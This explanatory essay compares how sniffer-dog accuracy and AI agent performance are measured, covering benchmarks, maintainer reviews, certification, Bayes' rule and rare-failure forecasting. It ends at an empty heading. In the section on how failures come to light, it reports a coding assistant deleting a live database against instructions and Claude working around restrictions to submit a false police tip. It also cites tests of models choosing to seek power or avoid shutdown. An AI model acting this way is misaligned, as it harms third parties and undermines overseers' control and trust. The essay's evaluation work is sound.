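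Suppose that 10 percent of the people in a pub are carrying drugs and that 59 percent of the rest would admit some contact with drugs if an officer stopped them, as people did in the Ombudsman's records. The police method counts both groups as correct alerts, so a dog that alerted at random would be 63 percent accurate. The real dogs may have been far better than random, but a figure of 70 percent is weak evidence that they were.

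The questioning was also not neutral. The Ombudsman's observers heard an officer ask a man whether anyone had smoked around him. When he said yes, the officer told him that was probably why the dog had alerted. Others changed their answers when they heard they would be searched. These admissions may still be true, and denials are also unreliable, because a person with drugs at home has good reason to deny everything.

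Lock and Bodkin quote a police spokeswoman who said that most searches after an alert led either to drugs or to an admission of recent contact with them. Because the police still count admissions, her statement and the 25 percent hit rate can both be true of the same searches.

### Drugs that the dog missed

Search logs don't record drugs that the dogs miss, and the New South Wales police didn't record how many people their dogs had sniffed. The Ombudsman heard that heroin users had learned to carry the drug in their mouths and no longer worried about the dogs, but search logs can't confirm or refute this.

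A successful operation may therefore miss most of the drugs present. In January 2004 police took up to four dogs a day to the Big Day Out, a two-day concert in Sydney, and to the trains serving it. They found drugs in 59 percent of the 414 searches they made after alerts, more than twice the usual rate, and described the results as excellent.

But the police expected about 52,000 people each day. If one visitor in 50 carried drugs, there were about 2,000 carriers, and the 245 finds account for roughly an eighth of them. The others may have got past a dog or never met one, since the dogs worked only until early afternoon.

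A handler who calls only the clearest alerts will tend to have a higher hit rate than one who calls every likely alert, even if the second finds many more drugs. One New South Wales handler saw a dog take an interest in both sides of a person's body, decided that it was smelling smoke, and didn't call an alert. That was sensible and may well have spared someone a pointless search, but if the handler was wrong, neither the drugs nor the decision appears in the log.

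Counting everyone the dogs sniff would help a little. Florida police once stopped about 1,330 cars at roadblocks over two days and searched only when two dogs had alerted. The dogs alerted on 28 cars, and police made one drug arrest. NACDL and ACLU call this a 96 percent false alert rate, meaning the share of alerts that were wrong. The unsuccessful alerts were only about 2 percent of all the cars, which makes the dogs look far better, but calculating that figure requires knowing how many cars they sniffed.

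The Florida count still does not show whether there were drugs in the other 1,300 or so cars. To find out, police would have to search a random sample of cars or people that drew no alert. The Ombudsman notes that police in New South Wales may stop drivers at random for a breath test but need a reasonable suspicion to detain and search someone for drugs. So a working dog's detection rate is unknown partly because the law rightly protects people who have given police no reason to search them.

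### Missing and selective logs

Official data omit many searches. Illinois gave police no guidance on what counted as an alert, and most departments reported only a handful of searches. The Chicago police and the Illinois State Police reported none for the period that the *Tribune* examined. Yet HuffPost later obtained a log of 136 alerts by a single State Police dog unit from the same years. The State Police had written reports on its dogs, but the state's data did not include the results.

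According to the ACLU of Illinois, about 19 percent of the state's law enforcement agencies still failed to submit their legally required traffic stop reports for 2022.

The New South Wales records are better but still have gaps. Nearly a fifth of the entries in the Ombudsman's data had no reference number linking them to a police report. According to Lock and Bodkin, the state's police watchdog later audited strip searches at five festivals and found that officers routinely failed to complete the forms properly. When the NSW Police Force (2025) released figures for eight festivals, it warned that its method could count unrelated searches in the same suburb. It listed how many strip searches involved a dog and how many found drugs, but not how many involved a dog and found drugs, so readers cannot calculate the dogs' hit rate from these figures.

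Missing records distort a hit rate most when they are records of empty searches. The handler in *Harris* recorded only alerts that led to arrests, so the dog's record could hardly have been bad. Official statistics can have a milder form of the same problem. A later study of New South Wales dogs, which its researchers described for the Australian broadcaster SBS, used incidents that had led to a formal police response. Those incidents are a sensible basis for studying whom the police punish, but they would be useless for calculating a hit rate because they leave out alerts that led to no formal response. In the Ombudsman's data, police took no recorded action after 75 percent of alerts.

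### What a hit rate can establish

A complete log can show how often a search after an alert finds something. This rate mattered most to the Ombudsman because possessing drugs is an offence but smelling of them is not. Someone who has done nothing wrong is innocent whether the dog smelled last night's smoke or made a mistake. Based on the 26 percent figure, the Ombudsman concluded that an alert alone did not give police a reasonable suspicion that a person was carrying drugs.

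Redfern Legal Centre's figures also include 75,755 strip searches between 2014 and 2023 that did not follow an alert. Officers found drugs in 11 percent of them, compared with 40 percent of the strip searches that did. The two groups probably differed in other ways, such as where police stopped people, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the dogs. But it is large enough to suggest that an alert is useful evidence of drugs, even if officers often find nothing.

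A search may find nothing because the dog made an error or because it responded correctly to residual odour, so the same records cannot establish how often the dogs were wrong. They do not support Redfern Legal Centre's description of the six in ten strip searches that found nothing as "incorrect indications", or handlers' belief, reported by the Police Association, that their dogs were right well over 90 percent of the time.

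## How AI agents are tested and how their scores hold up in use

When officers search a car and find nothing, they can't tell whether the dog made a mistake. Researchers who study AI agents, however, can keep the work an agent did in a test, show it to people who would have to use it, and count how often those people agree with the test result.

### How a test works

SWE-bench Verified, a common test of coding agents, contains 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. Each problem is a fault that someone reported and a programmer fixed. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the test, the agent receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, then writes its own fix. It normally works in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off so that the agent's mistakes can't damage anything outside it.

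An automatic grader then runs two sets of checks on the new code. The first set failed before the programmer's fix and should now pass. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass, which shows that the agent hasn't broken anything else the checks cover. The agent solves a problem only if its code passes both sets, and its score is the share of problems it solves.

A score of 60 percent on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way, much smaller than the margin for a dog team tested on 12 targets. This margin covers only the chance involved in which problems were selected. It doesn't account for differences between the test problems and a customer's.

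Most published scores come from running each task once, so they can't show how consistent an agent is. If an agent completes a task in 80 percent of attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts (pass@4) is 99.8 percent, but its chance of succeeding all four times (pass^4) is 41 percent. Pass@4 is the relevant figure when a programmer can check four attempts and keep the best, while pass^4 is much closer to what a firm needs to know when the agent answers customers with nobody checking.

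### What certificates for agents cover

The formal certificates available in late 2026 mostly cover things other than how often an agent finishes its work. A startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched one of them, AIUC-1, in 2025. It has more than 50 requirements in six areas, including security, reliability and privacy, according to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

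The process takes most organisations four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The vendor chooses which agents to submit, and AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and help close them. AIUC then tests the agents with hostile scenarios to see whether they invent facts, leak data or use their tools unsafely. After that, an accredited auditor such as Schellman examines the evidence. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter, and the auditor returns every year. The quarterly tests involve thousands of simulated attacks, according to LRQA, another assurance firm.

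These tests mainly check whether someone can provoke the agent into doing harm. A customer-service agent could withstand every attack and still refund the wrong amount in one conversation out of ten. Sniffer dogs are at least certified on their detection and false alert rates.

The independence of the tester is also a concern. Standard 092 requires dog teams to be assessed by someone who doesn't routinely train them. AIUC helps vendors prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to the firms it certifies. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would have to pay for the losses if a certified agent went wrong. That is a fair answer if AIUC insures a good share of the agents it certifies and claims arrive soon enough to affect its judgement.

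AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor also decides what the certificate covers. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which model version, tools and data the auditor examined. Dog certifiers deal with the same problem by naming one handler and one dog on each certificate. Swapping the model inside a certified agent is comparable to replacing the named dog with another.

AIUC-1 is spreading, especially in business software. Early holders of the certificate include UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, joined AIUC in offering a review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A month later BlackLine, which sells accounting software, announced that it had the certificate (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026).

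Certification to ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI, not how a particular agent behaves. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is guidance and leads to no certificate. UL, a product-safety company, certifies AI products for three years, with yearly checks, according to AI CERTs' *UL 3115*. A vendor may replace the underlying model several times before the certificate runs out.

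The European Union's AI Act will require the providers of some agents to complete a conformity assessment before putting them on the market. The requirement covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. For most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, Article 43 lets providers carry out the assessment themselves. Solozobov's *DEMM-Bench* (2026) gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

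### When maintainers review code that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is the most direct comparison between an agent's score and a user's judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project. They reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 of the SWE-bench problems, along with 47 of the original human fixes, without knowing which were which.

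The grader passed 265 of the 475 attempts (five at each of 95 problems), or 56 percent. METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower on average, so they would have accepted about 21 percent. If we treat a pass from the grader like a dog's alert, a little under 40 percent of the alerts led to code that the maintainers wanted.

But the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, all of which their projects had already adopted. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so that a model with 34 percent acceptance would score 50 percent. This reduces the average gap to 24.2 points. The adjustment is right if the maintainers reject about a third of good changes roughly at random and never accept a bad one. If they sometimes accept bad ones, the real gap is larger.

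The grader and the maintainers applied different standards of success to the same code, so a fall in performance after the test cannot explain why their results differed. The New South Wales police and the Ombudsman also disagreed about what counted as success in the dogs' alerts.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the fault, or broke another part of the program, even though they had passed every check. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The size of the gap therefore depends on the user, because a company that will maintain the code for ten years cares about both problems, but someone who needs a program to run once may not care about its style. METR also tried a lower standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being acceptable. About 85 percent of the human fixes met this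 standard, but the models' scores were still only about half of their scores from the grader.

The models were at a disadvantage in the study because each had a single attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the remaining problems. But the models also had an advantage, because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally expect a programmer to supply. The problems were also small, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines. METR's *Research Update* (2025) had looked at 18 larger tasks and also found that code that worked was often not fit to use as it stood.

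The newest model in the 2026 study dates from September 2025, so the 24 points may not apply to current agents. METR's figures suggest that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores. When only the best model of each period is included, the difference falls to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

Records from real projects look much better at first. Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, an undated count of public code changes, reports that projects merged 92 percent of Claude Code's changes and 43 percent of those from Jules, a rival agent. But some agents merge their own changes, and Amplifying warns that a high merge rate with few reviews doesn't mean a person approved the work. People may also discard an agent's worst efforts before submitting anything, which would leave those failures out of the figures,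 much as a handler's log can leave out empty searches.

### When the grader is too strict

Graders also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a SWE-bench problem whose checks look for a function with a particular name, which a correct fix doesn't need, so many valid solutions fail. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, such faults arise because a programmer wrote the checks to confirm one specific fix, and they can be too narrow to judge other solutions.

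It is hard to say how often graders reject valid fixes. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified were faulty in some way. METR had its maintainers review a few changes that the grader had failed, covering 27 problems, and found one problem where the grader had rejected a valid fix. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be as high as 16 percent. Correcting for even that rate would close only about 7 points of the 35-point raw gap, so for these models the grader was too lenient much more often than it was too strict.

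Another test, τ-bench, was much worse. In it, an agent deals with simulated customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' scores rose significantly. The agents' confidence in their own work also looked more justified, because being sure of a right answer had counted as overconfidence when the answer key was wrong.

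Such corrections make progress harder to judge, since a score can rise because someone repaired the test. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail and tried to separate real gains from these repairs. They still found substantial and credible progress in choosing the right tool for a single request, in short web tasks and in narrow coding tasks. METR likewise does not dismiss SWE-bench as a way to compare models. The score may still help rank the candidates, as with Standard 092 for dogs.

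### Getting it right every time

Even a correctly graded test can mislead if each task is run only once. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. They ran every task five times, then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random.

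The overall reliability score averaged the agent's consistency, its robustness to these changes and how well its stated confidence matched its results. Accuracy rose substantially over the two years, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model has more ways to attempt a task.

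The consistency figures are, if anything, too high. An agent with a 50 percent chance of succeeding at every task should score 0, but it would score about 0.2 on average because no agent can succeed in exactly half of five runs.

Most models' scores held up when tools failed or data formats changed, and recent models broke the rules of their task less often. Many were more sensitive to wording than to these changes, though one might expect the reverse. A request to "end my plan" might fail where "cancel my subscription" had worked, which matters because customers phrase the same request differently.

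The evidence covers only two tests, one of them cut to 26 tasks, with a single software set-up for each. Another research team might reasonably have combined the measures differently and found a different trend.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested newer models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The exam has 136 groups of four closely related questions. The researchers asked each model every question six times and used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if asked each of the four questions in a group four times. The table shows one leading model from each of three companies and the lowest-scoring of the 18 models.

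| Model | Right on a single try | Right 4 times out of 4 on one question | Right all 16 times in a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries and averaged 86 percent when they had to be right all 16 times. Much of that drop has a cause other than inconsistency. If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of being right on every try, it would get all 16 right only 61 percent of the time. The actual average is much higher because the errors cluster on certain questions.

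GPT-6.2 Astra loses only 0.3 points when it has to answer the same question four times. Nearly all its errors are on questions it always gets wrong, and even one of these makes a group fail. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from questions it sometimes answered correctly.

Kelly and colleagues made the exam hard by keeping only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday questions would produce fewer errors. People averaged 91 percent on a single try, below the best models, but nobody tested people under the 16-answer rule. The models also answered single questions without tools. An agent that must get dozens of steps right could do worse, or better if it notices and corrects its own mistakes.

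### How firms make agents usable

A firm can use an agent that sometimes makes mistakes if someone can catch them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents that were in use or on trial in 2025. They found that 68 percent of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 percent relied mainly on people to judge the results. Just over half mainly served the firm's own employees. Several teams had deliberately started with employees because mistakes did less harm inside the company and more people were there to notice them.

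These arrangements change what a field record measures. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 percent of the letters it drafts, and an employee catches nine in ten of those mistakes. Customers then receive a faulty letter 1 percent of the time. The agent's test score of 90 percent and its field record of 99 percent are both accurate. If the firm later removes the employee, the field record will fall to 90 percent even though the agent hasn't changed.

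An agent's record in the field therefore reflects its supervisors' work as well as its own, much as a dog's record partly reflects its handler's. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but would be unacceptable working alone.

Three quarters of the teams at these firms used no formal benchmarks and relied instead on expert feedback or on comparing how versions performed with real users. Some kept old models running because a newer one had broken their set-up. An upgrade can therefore make an agent worse at its job even if the new model scores higher on public tests.

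Agents were also useful in the field. Interviewed teams said that even agents that took several minutes over a task were about ten times as fast as people. However, Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and studied only agents that had reached at least a trial, so projects that failed earlier are missing. The survey shows how surviving agents operate, but it is weaker evidence that restrictions made them succeed.

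### How failures come to light

Some failures are obvious. Rabanser and colleagues mention a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. Less obvious failures may go unnoticed for a long time.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

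*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one of the cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it filled in a Philadelphia police form and claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached an investigator. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

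These cases all happened while Claude's developer was evaluating it or using it internally, where one would expect supervision to be closest. They are still evidence about behaviour outside a sandbox, because the websites and the police form were real. But a list of incidents isn't enough to calculate a failure rate without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and it leaves out any failure nobody has noticed.

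An agent's developer can look for the agent's misses. Software can record every page an agent opens and every command it runs, including in sessions that seemed to go well. The developer can then take a random sample of the tasks the agent reported as finished and check whether they were. If the agent's job is to find security flaws, engineers can inspect some of the files it passed as clean and estimate how many flaws it misses. The police are not allowed to check a dog's misses in this way. This gives agents a clear advantage over dogs, but only if the firm keeps the logs and pays someone to check them.

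A full log of actions can still leave out what an investigator needs. It may show that an agent deleted a folder but not who authorised the deletion or which version of the rules the agent was following. Solozobov built 64 artificial cases, removed or damaged parts of the records, and tested simple rules for deciding whether a record could answer such questions. Accepting any record that contained a step-by-step trace overstated what the records could answer in 75 percent of the cases. Because the cases were artificial, the figure is little evidence of how often real companies' logs fall short. In the Philadelphia case, a record of what the model typed clearly survived, because Brinsa quotes from it, but the false tip still took two months to come to light.

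## Why a good test score can go with many wrong alerts

In the invented example of 1,000 cars, half of a good team's alerts were wrong because only one car in ten held drugs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the share of alerts that are correct when a different proportion of cars hold drugs.

### From test rates to a hit rate

Call the base rate *b*, the detection rate *d* and the false alert rate *f*. If a team sniffs *N* items, *bN* of them hold a target, and the team alerts on *dbN* of those. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* items hold nothing, and the team alerts on *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of them. Dividing the correct alerts by all the alerts removes *N*:

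hit rate = *bd* / (*bd* + *f*(1 − *b*))

A team that only just passes Standard 092 finds 90 percent of targets and alerts on 10 percent of blanks. For every 1,000 items it sniffs, we should expect roughly these results:

| Items that hold a target | Correct alerts | False alerts | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 1 in 5 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 1 in 10 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
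| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 | 99.9 | 0.9% |

Working with odds is often quicker. An alert multiplies the odds that a target is present by *d*/*f*, which is 9 for this team. If one item in 100 holds a target, the odds are 1 to 99 before the alert and 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, after it.

When targets are rare, the hit rate (the share of alerts that are correct) depends much more on the false alert rate than on the detection rate. With one target in 100, a team that finds 90 percent of targets and alerts on 10 percent of blanks has a hit rate of 8 percent. Finding every target would raise that to 9 percent, while cutting false alerts to 1 percent of blanks would raise it to 48 percent. A test with no false alerts on ten blanks is compatible with a false alert rate of up to 26 percent, so a team that passed it and finds 90 percent of targets could have a hit rate anywhere between 3 and 100 percent at that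 base rate.

The formula also shows that hit rates alone are a poor measure of how accurate the New South Wales dogs were. Officers found drugs after 39 percent of alerts at dance parties and 23 percent of alerts in licensed premises. Dogs at the Standard 092 pass mark would produce both figures if about 7 percent of people at the parties and 3 percent of those in the licensed premises were carrying drugs. Nobody knows the true shares, so the dogs may have been better or worse than the pass mark. A difference in how common carriers were is a less convincing explanation for the gap between the dog with a 12 percent hit rate and the dog with 45 percent. If both were at the pass mark, carriers would have to be more than five times as common in the crowds the second dog searched.

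Bombs are so rare that the share of a dog's field alerts that are correct is almost useless for judging how well it detects them. If one bag in a million held a bomb, a team that just met the certification test's pass mark would give more than 100,000 false alerts for every bomb it found. Even an excellent team would probably go its whole career without a correct alert outside training.

### A respectable hit rate from a dog that nearly always alerts

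A high hit rate can also mislead. *United States of America v. Larry Bentley* (Wood, 2015), a federal appeals court opinion, reports that officers found drugs after 59.5 percent of the alerts by Lex, a drug dog in Bloomington, Illinois, but that Lex alerted in 93 percent of his car sniffs.

Multiplying the two figures shows that officers found drugs in 55.3 percent of the cars Lex sniffed, so at least that share held drugs. If he never missed, the cars he passed over were all clean, and his alert raised the chance of finding drugs from 55.3 to 59.5 percent. If he missed some, the share of cars with drugs was higher and his alert raised the chance by less.

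Even if Lex found every car with drugs, he must have alerted on 84 percent of the clean ones. His alert therefore multiplied the odds that a car had drugs by about 1.2 at best, compared with 9 for a team at the pass mark.

The calculation depends on both percentages describing the same set of sniffs. It also assumes that officers found drugs whenever a car they searched held any, but this matters less, because an alert from a dog that alerts at 93 percent of cars can't raise the chance of drugs by a factor of more than 1/0.93, or about 1.08, whatever the base rate. Some of Lex's alerts on empty cars may have been correct responses to residual odour, but they still gave officers almost no help in deciding which cars to search.

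Most of the credit for Lex's hit rate probably belongs to the officers. The founder of the institute that trained him testified that police called for Lex only when they already suspected drugs. Larry Bentley had changed his story about where the car's owner lived, and officers had seen a spare tyre on the back seat. They found nearly 15 kilograms of cocaine. Wood asks what would follow if Lex alerted every time, and Bayes' rule gives the answer. When *d* and *f* are both 100 percent, the hit rate equals the base rate, so the dog's record is simply a record of the officers' hunches. (The court nonetheless upheld the search.)

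A dog with a low hit rate can be far more useful than one with a much higher hit rate. If 8 percent of cars held drugs, a team at the pass mark would have a hit rate of 44 percent, and each alert would make drugs more than five times as likely. The dogs at the Florida roadblocks alerted on 28 of about 1,330 cars, and police made only one drug arrest. Because the dogs alerted on so few cars, each alert could have made drugs up to 47 times as likely, although nobody knows how often those dogs missed drugs.

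### Dogs that sniffed for COVID-19

Police rarely learn what was in the cars a dog did not alert to. Medical researchers can check every result, because they can give a laboratory test to everyone the dog sniffs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, two groups tested dogs under controlled conditions and then took them to busy public places.

At Helsinki airport, Finnish researchers gave each of four dogs 420 skin swabs in a blinded test. About 27 percent of the swabs came from infected people. The dogs found 92 percent of those and alerted on 9 percent of the rest, which is close to the Standard 092 pass mark. Of their alerts, 84 percent were correct. The researchers calculated that 88 percent of the same dogs' alerts would be correct if 40 percent of people were infected, as in a hospital during an outbreak. If 1 percent were infected, about 10 percent of alerts would be correct.

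The researchers then compared the dogs' responses with laboratory tests on 303 arriving passengers. Only three passengers tested positive, and the dogs missed all three. The dogs also alerted on four people who tested negative, so every alert was wrong. On closer examination, the researchers judged that only one of the three positives was an early infection, and one case is too few to estimate a detection rate. That passenger also had a virus variant that the dogs had not met in training.

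The researchers planted 155 swabs from known patients during the dogs' working days to check whether they could still find the virus. The dogs found almost 99 percent of them. This is good evidence that they hadn't lost the skill, though the planted swabs had been in storage and may have smelled different from a passenger's fresh swab.

The 300 negative results are more informative than the three positive ones. At the false alert rate from the blinded test, the dogs should have given about 27 false alerts, but they gave four, a rate of 1.3 percent. If they had kept to that rate and still found 92 percent of infections, about 41 percent of their alerts would have been correct at a base rate of 1 percent, four times what the researchers had predicted. A dog's rates can change when targets become rare, so Bayes' rule can give a wrong prediction when it uses rates from a test.

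*Highly sensitive scent-detection of COVID-19 patients in vivo by trained dogs* (Vesga, Agudelo and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in Medellín, Colombia, in which dogs sniffed people directly. The researchers first ran a trial with hospital patients, hospital staff and government employees. Seventy-five days later, they took three of the dogs to a metro station without warning the trainers.

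| | Trial | Metro |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 10.9% | 3.1% |
| Detection rate | 95.9% | 68.6% |
| False alert rate | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Hit rate | 69.7% | 28.2% |

The hit rate would have fallen to about 38 percent even if the dogs had performed exactly as before, because a smaller share of the people they checked were infected. It fell about ten points further, mostly because of infections the dogs missed. Vesga and colleagues instead blame stray odours, which they believe caused many more false alerts. But in their own figures the false alert rate rose only from 4.9 to 5.6 percent, which by itself would have lowered the hit rate by about three points.

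The paper also shows how rare targets can make a dog look better than it is. In the metro, the dogs detected 69 percent of infected people, but the abstract gives the figure as more than 99 percent. The 99 percent is actually the share of people without an alert who were uninfected. Since about 97 percent of the riders were uninfected, a dog that never alerted would have scored 97 percent on this measure. It would also have scored 97 percent on overall accuracy, the share of all responses that were correct, while the working dogs scored 94 percent.

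### Agents that raise alerts

The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that looks for fraudulent payments or security flaws. Suppose an agent catches 95 percent of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. In a test where half the payments are fraudulent, 99 percent of the agent's flags are right, but in a bank where one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 9 percent of its flags are right.

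Some of the best public records of this kind come from curl, a program for transferring data that runs in most phones, cars and televisions. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, a service that uses AI to search open-source software for security flaws, sent the project 45 reports of vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11 percent, according to the project's leader, Daniel Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. They classed another 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described.

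Earlier scans of curl had similar results. In May, Anthropic's Mythos model listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but the maintainers agreed with only one (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026). In June, an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, presumably using OpenAI's models, reported 22 issues. A week later, the maintainers were treating one as a vulnerability (Stenberg, weekly email, 12 June 2026). Across all sources, about 15 to 16 percent of reports in the spring were confirmed, and nearly all the reports were written with AI help (Stenberg, *High-Quality Chaos*, 2026).

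Anthropic's own figures look very different. According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings in open-source software by 2 November 2026 and judged 94.2 percent of them valid.

Most of this disagreement is about what counts as a find, as it was with the admissions in New South Wales. The outside firms count a finding as valid if the bug is real, even when the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the threats they try to guard against. Of the 45 reports to curl, 41 (91 percent) identified real problems, which is close to Anthropic's figure. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

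The rarity of serious flaws probably explains part of that eagerness. Curl's programmers have written or rewritten each line about four times on average, so the code may contain few serious flaws and many obscure bugs that no user has encountered. An agent that mistakes even a modest share of harmless bugs for vulnerabilities would then report mostly harmless ones. We can't test this with the formula, because nobody knows how many bugs the agent examined and correctly set aside. Lazarowski and colleagues describe the same problem with dogs that search freely. The maintainers have also become stricter about what they accept as a minor vulnerability, which lowers the share of reports they confirm even if the agent hasn't changed.

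The 94 percent may not apply to findings that no outside firm has reviewed. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and the company gives priority to those that look most serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, also questions the rate, then 91.4 percent, because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. I put little weight on that comparison.

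Nearly 2,100 other findings were still waiting for a fix, and a duplicate can be a real flaw that somebody else reported first. Garrity's figures on severity are stronger evidence. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. For a firm that acts only on serious flaws, the hit rate is therefore well below the share of bugs that are real.

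A tool with a low hit rate may still be worth using. OSS-Scanner also led to the discovery of what Stenberg calls one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in a long time. A wrong flag gives a maintainer some extra reading, while a drug dog's wrong alert can lead to an innocent person being searched. But the reading adds up, and Stenberg describes curl's main maintainers as overloaded.

### Rare failures in agents that act

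Most agents carry out tasks instead of raising alerts, so the rare event that matters is their own serious failure, such as deleting a customer's database. The problem is that a test can be too small to reveal such a rare failure.

Suppose an agent fails seriously in one run out of 10,000. It has a 97 percent chance (0.9999³⁰⁰) of getting through a 300-task test without a serious failure, but a million runs after release will produce about 100 of them. This happens even if the agent gets no worse after release and the test is done correctly. As with blanks in a dog test, 300 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent, which could still mean nearly 10,000 failures in a million runs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

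Repeating the same tasks isn't always enough to reveal a rare failure. If the agent fails every time on one unusual kind of task, and one task in 10,000 is of that kind, a developer could run each of 300 test tasks 100 times and still have a 97 percent chance of missing the failure, because the 30,000 runs would cover only 300 situations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to predict such failures from a small test. Normally a tester asks a model each question once and records whether the answer is harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that each question will produce a harmful answer. A question that gets a harmful answer once in 500 times will usually look harmless in an ordinary test, but its 0.2 percent probability of a harmful answer can be measured and used as a warning.

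For the forecast, the researchers then convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest, which belong to the most dangerous questions in the test. Extreme scores tend to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so the researchers fit a line to these ten and extend it to estimate the score of the worst question among, say, 90,000 when they have tested only 900.

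The method was tested on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 questions for each. The forecast for the worst question was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were much further off. The forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make an AI model look safer than it is.

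The total risk can be high even when each question is nearly safe. If each of a million questions has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 percent.

Another experiment came closer to testing how agents behave. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a particular job. They then gave the same model, under these prompts, multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. From a small test, they forecast the highest probability of a bad choice across many prompts. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 when no prompt in the small test had made the bad choice the more likely one. A model's answers to a questionnaire are much easier to measure than its actions, and may not predict them well.

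The forecasts also assume that users will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, and attackers in particular have good reason to ask different ones. The researchers checked the forecasts only up to 1,000 times the size of the test, while popular models answer billions of questions. Agents also take longer to test. A chatbot can answer the same question 100 times quickly, but 100 attempts at each of 1,000 hour-long tasks would take 100,000 hours of running time. Even so, a developer learns more from estimating small probabilities than from seeing 300 passes in a row.

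### Where rarity does not matter

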